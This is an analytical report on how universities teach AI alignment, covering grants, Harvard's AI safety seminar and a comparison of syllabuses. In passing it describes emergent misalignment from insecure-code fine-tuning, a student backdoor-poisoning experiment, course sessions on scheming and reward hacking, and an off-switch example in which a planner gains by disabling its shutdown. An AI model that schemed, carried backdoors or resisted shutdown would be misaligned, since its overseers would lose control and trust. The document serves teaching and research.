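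This has two possible reasons, with different implications for premise 3. Open Philanthropy may have received many good proposals for alignment courses and preferred courses on other topics, or it may have received very few. The second seems more likely, since alignment was the first topic it named and most of these awards date from 2021 to 2023, when few professors worked on the subject. But Open Philanthropy has not said how many people applied. It also named eight courses it had not paid for but would have been excited to fund, and only one, taught by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, was about the safety of advanced AI.

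Open Philanthropy's four grants for university courses on AI were small. Illinois received $58,141 for Ben Levinstein's "Computation and Humanity's Future", which was to cover alignment and other topics in computer science and philosophy. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* lists $31,773 for Brown's course. Pavia received €22,000, then worth about $23,245, in a grant that Longterm Wiki's *University of Pavia — Law, Ethics, and AI Course Development* dates to February 2023. The smallest grant was $15,524 for Jared Moore's course at the University of Washington, listed in Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*.

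The fifth award went to a company rather than a university. Good Ventures' *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* describes a $30,000 grant to Mike X Cohen's company, Sincxpress Education, for an interpretability course that the company would sell through the website Udemy. Part of the money was for free teaching videos. Such a course may reach more students than a seminar, but it doesn't show whether universities will teach the subject.

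### Which courses lasted

Brown's course is the easiest to trace, because he has published his syllabuses and a record of his teaching. He lists "Human-AI Alignment" for the autumns of 2022 and 2023 but for no term since. Students rated it 5.57 out of 6 in the first year. In the second, they rated the graduate version 5.67 and the undergraduate version 4.89. In 2025 he taught general courses on artificial intelligence instead.

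It isn't clear why the course stopped, but a shortage of teachers may be the reason. Brown helps decide who teaches what in AI, machine learning and robotics at Utah, and has to make sure that somebody covers the core courses. An alignment elective needs the same few teachers as those courses. Utah hasn't abandoned the area, since Marasović (2026) planned an interpretability course, *CS 6966/5966*, for spring 2026.

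The Illinois course has lost its author. At one point the University of Illinois reported that Levinstein was developing the course and was on leave with a grant from the Mellon Foundation. *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (Leiter Reports, March 2026) announced that he had been on leave at Anthropic and would give up his university post that autumn to stay there. Another philosopher could take over his syllabus, but the terms of the course development grant did not require the department to find one.

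Moore taught his course in autumn 2022, soon after the award. The University of Washington's *Philosophy of AI* describes a seminar on what it means to think, which covers alignment alongside concepts such as consciousness and causation. It is unclear whether Washington or Pavia still offers the courses Open Philanthropy funded.

Courses outside AI may have had the same problem. David Manley of the University of Michigan received $46,696 for "Changing the World", a course about which global causes matter most. In *upcoming courses…*, Manley lists it among his past courses.

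The courses could remain useful after the teaching ends, because Coefficient Giving links to syllabuses for 12 of the 17 awards and lecturers elsewhere can copy the reading lists. The funder should know how many students each course reached, because grantees had to report it, but the list of awards contains no enrolment figures. Without them, outsiders cannot work out the programme's cost per student or compare it with the price of an online course.

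### Would universities just relabel existing work?

Steven Byrnes was thinking of endowed chairs when he warned about relabelling in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*. He had fewer doubts about funding a specific project under a specific professor, such as Steinhardt or Russell, because a funder can judge a project on its merits.

By that standard, Open Philanthropy designed its grants well. It paid a named person for a named course, saw a reading list beforehand, collected the syllabus afterwards, and left the university very little to spend on anything else. A professor would have found it hard to pass off an unrelated course as one on alignment. But Byrnes also worried that the money would pay for what professors were going to do anyway, and the terms offered less protection against that.

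The Utah grant, for example, went to a course that already existed. Brown (2022), in *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, set out a full course a year before the award. Brown (2023), under the same title, repeated the description and learning goals word for word, and the main change to the assessment was to raise the weight of the final project from 20 to 30 per cent. Open Philanthropy awarded the $31,773 in August 2023, the month the second run began. The money may have paid for an assistant or for time to improve the material.

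Whether the course was about alignment depends on how one defines the word. Brown's schedule for *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* in 2023 has 23 sessions with a set topic, not counting the introduction, guest lectures and project presentations. Seventeen dealt with how machines learn from people or assist them, for example by imitating a demonstration or working out someone's goal from what they do. Two were on alignment research in general, and one each was on checking whether a system is aligned, badly specified goals, ethics and existential risk.

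Brown had written his doctoral thesis on inferring goals from behaviour, so he was largely teaching what he already knew. Research on that subject led to the methods that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and two of the seventeen sessions covered those methods, so it would be too harsh to call this a robot learning course with a fashionable title. Most of the schedule was about alignment if the term means getting a system to do what its developers want. But Open Philanthropy had asked for courses about systems far more capable than their designers, and only a handful of sessions came close to that subject.

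Brown chose the title before he had the grant, so the money did not cause the relabelling, if that is what it was. Other academics have made the same choice. Scott Niekum, who supervised Brown's doctorate, is not on the list of grantees, but he offered a course called "AI Alignment" at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in spring 2026 (Niekum, 2026, *CS 690S*). Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists it again for the autumn and describes its subject as learning from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback. Professors who study how machines learn from people now seem willing to teach courses called alignment without a grant for it. A funder who wants them to spend more time on the harder problems would have to pay for those topics specifically and check the schedule as well as the title.

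### Other ways to spend the money

Open Philanthropy also gave Princeton $500,000 over four years for two doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, to develop courses, teach, do research and explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. The grant equals about four-fifths of the known cost of all 17 course awards, or $62,500 per student per year.

If the two students become professors, they could teach alignment for decades, so the grant may be worth its higher price. But Byrnes's objection applies more strongly to this kind of grant, because every alignment method involves optimisation somewhere and a student could describe much the same research in new terms. The effect on Princeton's teaching is hard to see so far. Henderson (2025) taught a seminar there on AI safety and alignment, *COS 598A*, with two assistants. Neither was Sun or Chen, though Sun and Chen may have helped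 with other courses.

Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts* records a $94,600 Open Philanthropy grant in April 2025 to release Anqi Liu, a professor at Johns Hopkins, from courses so that she could explore AI safety and prepare to work on it. The grant also covered a retreat for her and her doctoral students. This reduces teaching at the university in the short run, but it makes sense if the main obstacle to offering AI safety courses is that professors don't yet know the subject well enough to teach it.

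Some money for teaching materials went outside the usual university course. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* describes funding of $737,000 over two years, starting in September 2024, for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do research, run a mentorship scheme and write open course materials on interpretability. Any lecturer can use such materials, and they remain available when a professor changes jobs.

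The largest recent fund for alignment in universities paid for research. The British government's Alignment Project began in July 2025 and awarded its first 60 grants from a total of £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant is about £450,000, more than ten times the size of a typical course grant. Recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives and physicists at Stanford who want to make training more predictable. The scheme has since closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar one is unlikely in 2026.

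Even so, the response to the British scheme is relevant to premise 3. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that many researchers will at least propose work on alignment when the grants are large enough to support a research group. Some applicants had no doubt rewritten existing plans to suit the call, and some institutions were not universities. A funder looking for people to teach the subject could start with the 700 or more applicants who did not get a grant.

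Courses can still get money from Coefficient Giving through other grants. *Open call* (2026), which UC Santa Cruz sent to its science faculty in March, describes grants for building society's capacity to deal with risks from advanced AI. In-person and online courses are eligible, along with fellowships, conferences and podcasts, and the average grant is around $300,000. A professor who wants a summer free to write a syllabus could apply, but she would compete with organisations that train people full time.

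### The offer to copy Harvard's seminar

In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course, a research seminar in which students reproduced published results. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, his head teaching assistant described how they ran it and shared the assignments and grading rubrics for others to use. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker commented that the organisation would be excited to see more universities put on the seminar and might be able to help with administrative costs. The grantmaker invited professors and graduate students at research universities to fill in a form.

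This model is better than the earlier programme in one respect, because a new teacher can start from a course that has already worked. The teaching assistant wrote that he had begun talking to people who wanted to run a similar course, but there is no clear sign yet that the grantmaker's offer has led to a course elsewhere.

Administrative costs were probably not the main difficulty. The assistant stressed that the seminar had depended on staff willing to give it a great deal of time, and he was one of four assistants to a single professor. It had also relied heavily on guest lecturers. He believed a similar course could do well without famous guests, but somebody would still have to supervise the projects. Even at Harvard, most student groups came to him for advice because he was the member of the course staff most committed to AI safety.

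### Who is able to teach it

*The role of academia in AI Safety* suggested in 2022 that the main bottleneck might be a lack of experienced researchers who could act as mentors. The author hoped to work around this by defining smaller problems that senior people from other fields could take up. Alignment now has many more researchers, but companies employ many of them and recruit from the universities.

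Levinstein is one example. Another is Roger Grosse, who has taught alignment at Toronto and now divides his time between the university and Anthropic's alignment team, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*. Neither case is necessarily a loss for alignment research, and a professor who also works at a company can tell students about models that outsiders never see. But a department that relies on one such person can lose its course at short notice. A grant of $30,000 to $50,000 pays for a term or a summer, so it can't do much to keep someone a company wants to hire permanently.

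A reader of the Harvard account suggested a different cause. He worried mainly that the way computer science departments choose faculty would keep the people most committed to safety from ever teaching such courses, and less that people with only a moderate interest would teach them. If he is right, paying existing professors will not fully solve the problem, and a funder would also need to help alignment researchers get academic posts. Byrnes's objection to chairs applies here too, although a funder could reduce the risk by supporting a particular candidate rather than a chair.

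Training professors who already have posts may be quicker. Since 2023 Brown has helped teach machine learning, including some alignment, to groups of up to 30 academics from across Utah's campus. The workshops are meant to help them use AI in their own research, but the same format could prepare lecturers to spend a week or two on alignment in courses they already teach. They would need to understand a few experiments well, whereas running a whole seminar requires judging original projects across the field.

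The course grants were least suited to addressing this shortage of experts. They could give a willing expert time to write a course, but they did not produce more experts, and the department could still drop the course when the expert moved on. A funder could ask that a second teacher learn the material during the first run, or hold back part of the money until the department offers the course again. Either condition would cost little compared with the Princeton grant and would make the course more likely to continue after its first teacher left.

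## Harvard's AI safety course

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, taught Harvard's AI safety seminar, CS 2881R, in autumn 2025 with no agreed curriculum to start from. The seminar, which Coefficient Giving offered to help other universities run, is therefore a good test of the claim that a course requires agreement among experts. Barak asked for advice in public, left out parts of the field, and built the assignments around reproducing published experiments. He and his head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, also wrote openly about what went badly.

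### Choosing the content

Before the course, Barak asked readers of an internet forum what to teach. In *Call for suggestions*, he listed aims he called "somewhat conflicting". He wanted to cover the many ways AI could go wrong, from bias and surveillance to loss of control, along with policy, forecasting and lessons from fields such as aviation and drug safety. But he also wanted 80 per cent of the course to be technical, with recent research papers and practical projects.

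The replies reflected the divisions in the field. An employee of Redwood Research, who admitted bias, wanted a fairly large share of the course to cover scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour to gain power, and ways to contain such models. Another reader wanted Barak to teach the fundamental obstacles to alignment, much as complexity theorists teach proofs that whole families of methods cannot settle P versus NP. Someone who taught AI safety in a philosophy department sent a list of legal papers, including one on using tort law to deter catastrophes.

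One reader recommended an overview of agent foundations, particularly how an agent can reason about a more intelligent one. Barak replied that this was close to his background in complexity theory, which includes methods for a weak computer to check the work of a strong one, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The reader objected that empirical science needs some theory, and that Barak surely hadn't taught cryptography purely empirically.

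The schedule that Barak eventually published has no session on agent foundations. He was unusually well qualified to teach the subject and didn't claim that it was mistaken or unimportant, but he preferred experiments. The lack of agreement about what to teach didn't stop him from building a course, but it meant that he chose the content largely according to his own taste.

### Homework zero

Barak limited enrolment because computing power was scarce and he wanted to keep discussion manageable. Harvard and MIT students who wanted a place had to submit an assignment replicating a version of a result called emergent misalignment by early August, a month before the first lecture. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he called the assignment "homework zero" and offered to reimburse up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs.

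Jan Betley and colleagues had reported this result earlier in 2025. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI, yet the trained model gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On questions the team had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

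A comparison in the same study suggests why. The team trained another copy of the model on similar code, but the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, as well as from the code itself. MacDiarmid's inoculation prompting, described above, probably works for a similar reason.

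Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in much smaller models that anyone can download, for example by training them on bad medical advice. Barak's homework followed their version. Small models are cheap to train, which is presumably why $40 was enough.

In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Rinberg writes that 274 people filled in an interest form. The staff chose students based on their homework score, interest and background, and about 70 took the course. He doesn't say how many submitted the homework, so some of the other 200 may have withdrawn rather than been rejected. About half the class were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of them working towards doctorates.

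Homework zero showed the staff that applicants could run an experiment before anyone had to supervise them, but it also makes the course weaker evidence that universities can train people in large numbers. Rinberg thought the course would have gone less well as an undergraduate course, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and would forgive vague instructions. At least one student already had a strong interest in the subject. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, class notes by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, Jay mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group.

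### The thirteen sessions

The class met on Thursdays for nearly three hours. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) gives the following schedule.

| Date | Topic | Guest speakers listed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Introduction | None |
| 11 September | How developers train language models | None |
| 18 September | Attacks on models, and security | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
| 25 September | Model specifications | None |
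| 2 October | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
| 9 October | Recursive self-improvement | None |
| 16 October | Capabilities versus safety | None |
| 23 October | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research) and Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| 30 October | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| 6 November | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI) |
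| 13 November | Emotional reliance and persuasion | None |
| 20 November | Military and surveillance uses | None |
| 4 December | Possible futures, and student projects | None |

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Five of the thirteen sessions were mainly about policy or society. They covered content policies, economics, emotional reliance, military uses and possible futures. The lectures so can't have met Barak's target of 80 per cent technical content, although the practical work brought the whole course closer to it.

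Students read papers beforehand on Perusall, a website where they could comment on the text and reply to each other. Barak used their comments to see what confused them. In most weeks, a group of about four volunteers presented a small experiment related to the lecture. In the first week, Valerio Pepe presented one on how emergent misalignment generalises. The plan for the second week was to begin a model's instructions by telling it that it was a particular notable person, and to find out which of 10,000 names improved its test scores.

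Barak had worried that a week or so was too short for an experiment, but he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was pleasantly surprised after the first few lectures. He also liked hearing about the failures, because researchers usually present only the finished product. The volunteers did this work without a grade and in addition to their other assignments. Rinberg thought future students should get credit for it and more guidance on what to present.

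### Grading by replication

For the midterm, students replicated one of five papers suggested by the staff and made a small change, such as running the experiment on a different model. The final assignment was a paper of 5 to 10 pages and a poster, usually by a group of two to four. A group could extend a replication or attempt more open-ended research. Barak offered to reimburse about $50 per group for the midterm and $500 per final project, but most students spent much less. Rinberg counted about 23 final projects, so reimbursements for them could have totaled at most roughly $11,500, much less than the $30,000 to $50,000 that Open Philanthropy had expected to pay a professor for developing a course.

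Rinberg explains that a good assignment is hard to do and easy to check, and that recreating the main figure of a paper meets both conditions fairly well. The student has to get the model running, follow the method and explain any difference from the published result. The work is easy to check because the examiner already knows what the original researchers found.

This is especially useful in a disputed field, because examiners can agree on whether a student trained the model properly and compared it with an untrained copy even if they disagree about what emergent misalignment implies about superhuman systems.

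Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), which presents 19 of the projects, shows that replication can also lead to new findings. One group reproduced an Anthropic result in which a model sometimes detected and named a concept that researchers had inserted into its internal activity. A small open model named the concept 20 per cent of the time, but its success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was much better at judging how strongly the concept had been inserted, with up to 70 per cent accuracy. Another project studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The students trained 175 copies of a model on different amounts of poisoned data and found that the trigger worked half the time once about 3.6 per cent of the data was poisoned.

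Rinberg came to see replicating safety papers as a job for universities in general. He wrote that many of these papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked", and academics can find out when such results don't hold. Replication suits students because they can start without an original idea, and it is useful to the field even when it fails.

But replication doesn't remove every disagreement from grading. A failed attempt may mean that the paper's result was fragile or that the student made a mistake, and the examiner has to work out which. One group was unsure how closely its results had to match the original. For the open-ended projects, the staff also looked for a meaningful "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would help to make AI safer. Soares and Leike would probably give the same explanation very different marks. Replication also favours parts of the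 field where experiments are cheap, so a course that grades this way will tend to leave out agent foundations, whatever its teacher thinks of the subject.

AI tools are a more immediate problem. Barak encouraged students to use them as much as they could and raised his expectations accordingly. The twist in each assignment was partly meant to stop students from just running a coding agent on the original researchers' code. Rinberg thought this worked well enough in 2025 but warned that AI might eventually make such assignments too easy. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so that may already have happened. A teacher could respond by questioning students about their choices, and could do this in project meetings like the course's half-hour ones, which Rinberg found forced students to come prepared.

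### What the evaluation shows

Students liked the course. In its official evaluation, compiled in December, Harvard (2025) compares the course with the department's average on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Course | Department | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 4.43 | 3.99 | 35 |
| Materials | 4.41 | 4.13 | 34 |
| Assignments | 4.19 | 3.79 | 32 |
| Feedback on students' work | 3.59 | 3.68 | 32 |
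| Barak's teaching overall | 4.55 | 4.40 | 29 |
| Barak's accessibility outside class | 4.04 | 4.27 | 24 |

Of the 65 enrolled students, 44 (68 per cent) responded, but only 35 (54 per cent) rated the course overall. The other 30 may have liked it less. The staff had also selected students for their interest in the subject, while the department's average probably includes required courses.

Even a complete set of ratings would not measure how much students learned. The questionnaire collects opinions rather than testing knowledge, so a student who already knew most of the material could rate the course as highly as one who learned all of it there. Eighteen of 32 students said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so", but some students told Rinberg in a separate survey that it had confirmed interests they already had. The published projects are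 better evidence of ability, although they do not show what the students could do before the course. Barak could learn more by setting a task similar to homework zero at the end of term and comparing the results.

Students reported a median of five hours' work a week outside class. Ten out of 32 found the course easy or very easy, and only five found it difficult. In the comments, one student called it "fake, but in an interesting way" and warned future students not to expect to learn more machine learning.

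### Depth and staff time

Barak had anticipated this problem. He called the course a "tasting menu" and wrote that many of its topics deserved a course of their own, but he wasn't sure he wanted to change it. He also feared that students learned less when lectures became too philosophical and they didn't get enough practical work. The varied material made weekly homework hard to set, so he relied on the two projects.

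Many students valued the broad survey of the field. Others asked for problem sets, more technical lectures or more on interpretability, and one found the lectures on social effects very speculative. A teacher could meet most of these requests by turning some of the broader sessions into practical classes, but the course would lose some of the breadth Barak had wanted.

The guest speakers were a highlight for many students. Barak tried to make their lectures part of a connected course instead of a collection of what he called "canned talks". He may not have entirely succeeded. One student found the lectures uneven in quality, depending on the guest, and another complained that Barak often let the guests run the class.

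Some of the other complaints were typical of a first attempt. The staff announced the final projects only about a month before the deadline, did not always have grading criteria ready, and spread the course over several websites. Rinberg recommended starting the projects and sharing the criteria earlier. Feedback, the lowest-rated part of the course, may be harder to improve. Detailed comments on some 23 research projects take a lot of expert time, and this course already had one professor and four assistants for about 70 students.

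### Arguing with the experts

One student's main criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted more whole-class debate and more encouragement to question the guests, and thought that putting nearly every lecture on YouTube discouraged controversy. The same words appear under several questions in the evaluation, so they probably all came from this one very dissatisfied student. However, students in Rinberg's own survey also fairly strongly wanted more time to challenge speakers and contested claims.

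Of the 29 students who answered, 27 said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students who feel free to speak can still have too little time to do so, especially when a visiting expert is presenting. A course on a disputed subject should set aside time for discussion. For example, Barak could have turned off the camera for the last half hour and asked students to make the best case against the speaker.

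### A teacher who works for OpenAI

The criticism about industry is more serious because Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. He disclosed this on the course page and told students they could raise any concern with him, the other staff or the university administration. He added that he would count it as a success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

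About three weeks into the term, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was not sure how well he was handling the conflict. He mainly tried to address it by inviting a variety of speakers, but he found it easier to get them from OpenAI, whose methods he also knew best. A commenter was surprised, because many AI safety programmes had attracted good speakers from across the field, and suggested cold emails. Barak replied by naming seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. He said colleagues were more likely to say yes and he could better judge which of them would suit the course.

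His remedy worked better against bias towards OpenAI than against bias towards the industry. Eight of the ten guests worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the schedule lists none from a university. Speakers from rival companies may disagree about methods, but few are likely to tell students that nobody should be building these systems.

A reader of Rinberg's account noted that OpenAI's alignment blog describes wanting to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which he considered as dangerous as creating mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. He worried that courses with ties to the company would dismiss such fears and focus on short-term harms. Barak devoted one session to recursive self-improvement and most of another to scheming. But the readings on self-improvement mostly covered whether it would happen and how fast, and much less whether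 companies should attempt it.

Another reader did not think the connection to OpenAI was a problem in itself, as long as the teacher told students that many reasonable people consider what AI companies do highly irresponsible. He trusted that Barak had handled this reasonably. Telling students about the objection is a sensible minimum, but they would learn more from hearing it from someone who holds it.

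The connection also benefited both sides. Students met researchers whom few universities could attract, and one student thanked Barak for credits to use OpenAI's models. In the session on model specifications, students wrote their own, and Barak said that the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's specification. Some students would be delighted to have that influence, but others might not want their coursework to help a company, so a teacher in this position should tell the class about this possibility beforehand.

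### The second run

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026 and has posted students' notes on the first six lectures (Barak, 2026), which again covered how developers train models, recursive self-improvement and economics. The change in speakers answers some of the criticism. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture in 2025, but the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones gave it in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI because he doubted that it would act responsibly, spoke in the session on recursive self-improvement.

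Teachers elsewhere can use the recorded lectures, reading lists and assignments. A volunteer added the curriculum to a website for people who want to study AI safety on their own. The Fields Academy, which offers shared graduate courses in Toronto, lists Barak's notes as suggested material for its course on the mathematics of AI safety. But that course has its own syllabus, which includes a week on agency and decision theory.

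It isn't clear whether any university has adopted the whole seminar. Professors may prefer to borrow parts of it, as Barak probably would. In his original call for suggestions, he wrote that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and did not intend to adopt an entire existing curriculum.

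## Alignment syllabuses compared

If professors prefer to write their own courses, as Barak does, researchers' disagreements could mean that students at different universities learn very different things. Six published syllabuses from Canada, the United States, Britain and Japan suggest this has happened only in part. They mostly cover the same technical topics, but they differ over whether to include mathematical models of ideal agents, and few set aside much time for ethics or existential risk.

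### The six courses

Roger Grosse's alignment course at Toronto in winter 2024 had a weekly slot of almost three hours and required two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a final project (University of Toronto, 2024). The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) describes a graduate course taught in the same city by the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich. It has ten weeks of topics and two of student presentations, and a research project determines the whole grade. Students can attend online, so one teacher can teach students from several universities.

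Stanford's CS 120 is an undergraduate course that meets twice a week for a term. Students take weekly quizzes, write two reviews of other students' work and complete a project, which may be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations (Stanford University, 2025). Princeton's COS 598A was a seminar in spring 2025. Henderson gave half the marks for a project and just over a third for debates about research papers.

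The shortest course, the University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), lasted a week. It had four mornings of lectures by Fazl Barez, open to any Oxford student, and a day of guest speakers. Doctoral students from one programme also did practical exercises in the afternoons and wrote 1,500 words on one way that alignment can fail. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen's *Beyond Prompting* (2026) describes a course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, where students met once a week for seven weeks and did no programming.

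### Topic by topic

The table compares these courses with Harvard's 2025 course. "Yes" means that a topic has at least one session mostly to itself, "part" means that it shares a session with other subjects, and "no" means that it does not appear on the schedule. The Toronto column is based on Grosse's outline of topics.

| Topic | Toronto | Stanford | Princeton | Oxford | Fields | Shibaura | Harvard |
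|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | No |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Idealised agents | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Part | No |
| Existential risk | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
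| Governance | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part |
| Ethics, including whose values count | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | No | No |

The first four topics form a common core. Interpretability is in all seven courses, learning from human feedback and scalable oversight are in six each, and robustness is in five. The gaps are smaller than they look. Shibaura's plan doesn't mention human feedback, but its students discussed Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model partly on an AI's judgements of how well its answers follow written principles. They were also supposed to learn about attacks on models, although no session was devoted to the subject.

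The popularity of interpretability and the rarity of idealised agents match the preferences that alignment researchers reported to AE Studio.

Courses can use the same words for different material. Princeton had a week on "monitoring and control", with many readings about the engineering of autonomous machines, including filters that override a robot's controller before the robot does something dangerous. The Redwood Research employee who advised Barak to teach "control" meant ways to contain a model that is scheming against its developers. The courses also differ in depth. Oxford covered four training methods, benchmarks, evaluation and scalable oversight in one three-hour lecture, while Princeton spent almost as long on just scalable oversight and the choice of values.

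### Why the topics are so similar

The seven teachers had often seen each other's courses, so their choice of the same topics is weaker evidence that the field has an agreed core than it would be if they had chosen independently.

Elad Hazan taught a predecessor to Princeton's 2025 seminar in autumn 2023, according to his *Teaching*. Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* gives his reading list, and all ten readings listed under misspecified rewards and Constitutional AI also appear on Henderson's list. Hazan posted a link to his materials in reply to Barak's *Call for suggestions*, where another reader mentioned Grosse's course and Stanford's. The Fields Institute links to lecture notes by Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell.

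The courses also share speakers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, appears on the schedules at Princeton in April 2025, Harvard in September and Stanford in November. Barak was a guest at Princeton before he taught his own course.

Teachers presumably copy what they think is good, and copying saves them a lot of work. But copying also makes seven similar syllabuses weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

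Hazan's two graduate assistants for his alignment course were Xinyi Chen and Jennifer Sun, the doctoral students named in Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant to Princeton. It isn't clear whether the grant paid for their teaching that term.

Outside the core, a course's content can depend on which speakers are available. Stanford University (2024) listed 19 sessions for CS 120, and ten of those titles reappeared in 2025. The regular teacher, Max Lamparth, gave nine of those ten, including the ones on human preferences and scalable oversight. Only one guest returned. The 2024 guest lecture on ethics and alignment with multiple values was not repeated, although a new guest spoke about social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Governance had its own guest lecture in 2024 but only part of a session in 2025.

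### Idealised agents at Toronto

Grosse's course differed most from the others. He wanted students to study the risks of systems that nobody has built yet, and for roughly the first half of the term he used idealised models of powerful AI. One model is an optimal planner, which always finds the best way to reach its goal. Another is universal induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that considers every explanation a computer program could express. It gives shorter programs more weight, typically 2<sup>−n</sup> for a program n bits long.

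A small example shows why such models are useful. Suppose a planner gets a payoff of V if it keeps running and nothing if its operator switches it off, which will happen with probability p. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected payoff is (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, which reduces its payoff by c, it gets V − c. It therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever c is less than pV, even if its goal is something harmless like fetching coffee.

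A student can check that result in a minute and then question the assumptions. One is that the planner is certain its goal is right. If it were unsure what its operator wanted, an attempt to switch it off would be evidence that it was making a mistake, so it might do better to allow the shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), one of the readings for Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, analyses that case. Grosse accepted that future systems would differ from idealised models in crucial ways, but he thought the models were useful because students could change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still held.

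The second half of the course was about large language models. Students covered human feedback, interpretability, scalable oversight and how to keep models harmless under attack. They also looked at using social choice theory to combine diverse people's preferences.

Grosse used two teaching formats because the literature was uneven. For subjects such as robustness and interpretability, students presented and discussed published papers. Other ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that he thought newcomers would find hard to absorb or judge, so he organised them into lectures. To his knowledge, this was the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university, and three of the previous four courses were less than six months old.

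His experience suggests one reason idealised agents are missing from most of the other courses. A seminar built on student presentations can't easily include a subject that has few suitable papers, and writing lectures from scattered sources takes much longer than assigning readings. Other teachers leave the subject out on principle. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* says that the online course does not "yet" include research areas without an empirical machine learning component. Barak made much the same choice at Harvard.

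The Fields course spends one of its ten weeks on agency and decision theory. It covers mathematical models of goal-directed behaviour, including why an agent might seek power, and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Shibaura had a guest talk on agent foundations and corrigibility for a class that included students who knew very little machine learning. Students evidently don't need much preparation for an introduction to these ideas, though those who want to do research on them will need the mathematics.

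Researchers' disagreements about alignment affect what students learn. A student could easily finish the course at Stanford, Princeton or Oxford without studying the mathematical tradition.

### Existential risk and other meanings of alignment

None of the seven schedules has a session named after existential risk, but some include parts of the argument for it. Oxford and Harvard taught scheming, Fields covers power-seeking, and Grosse's introduction explained why a general and autonomous system might be dangerous in ways its designers never thought to check. Students therefore learn how a system might go wrong, but may not examine whether those failures would amount to a catastrophe.

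At Princeton, Hazan's seminar description began by asking about "existential and social risks". Henderson's later description kept most of the paragraph but asked about "safety risks" instead. The change may mean little by itself, but Hazan had also listed readings that criticised the idea of AI risk, including François Chollet's essay on why an intelligence explosion is implausible, and Henderson's reading list has no such group. At Stanford, the CS 120 page mentions existential risk in a statement on diversity, which notes that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature and encourages students to consider how authors' positions shape their views.

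A teacher can defend leaving out risks to human survival, since nobody can mark a student's estimate of the chance of extinction as right or wrong. But a funder like Open Philanthropy, which wanted courses to discuss these risks, could not assume that a course on alignment would cover them.

Ethics gets little time, partly because other courses may already cover it. Hazan excluded fairness for this reason, though he called it an important topic. This is sensible at Princeton, but a lecturer who copied his syllabus at a university without such courses would leave fairness untaught.

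The seven courses also vary less than alignment courses in general. All seven define the subject fairly broadly, whereas some other courses define it much more narrowly. Stanford's MS&E338, for example, covers only future superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people in practically every field. According to its course page, it excludes misuse by ill-intentioned people, bias, governance and how to combine conflicting human preferences.

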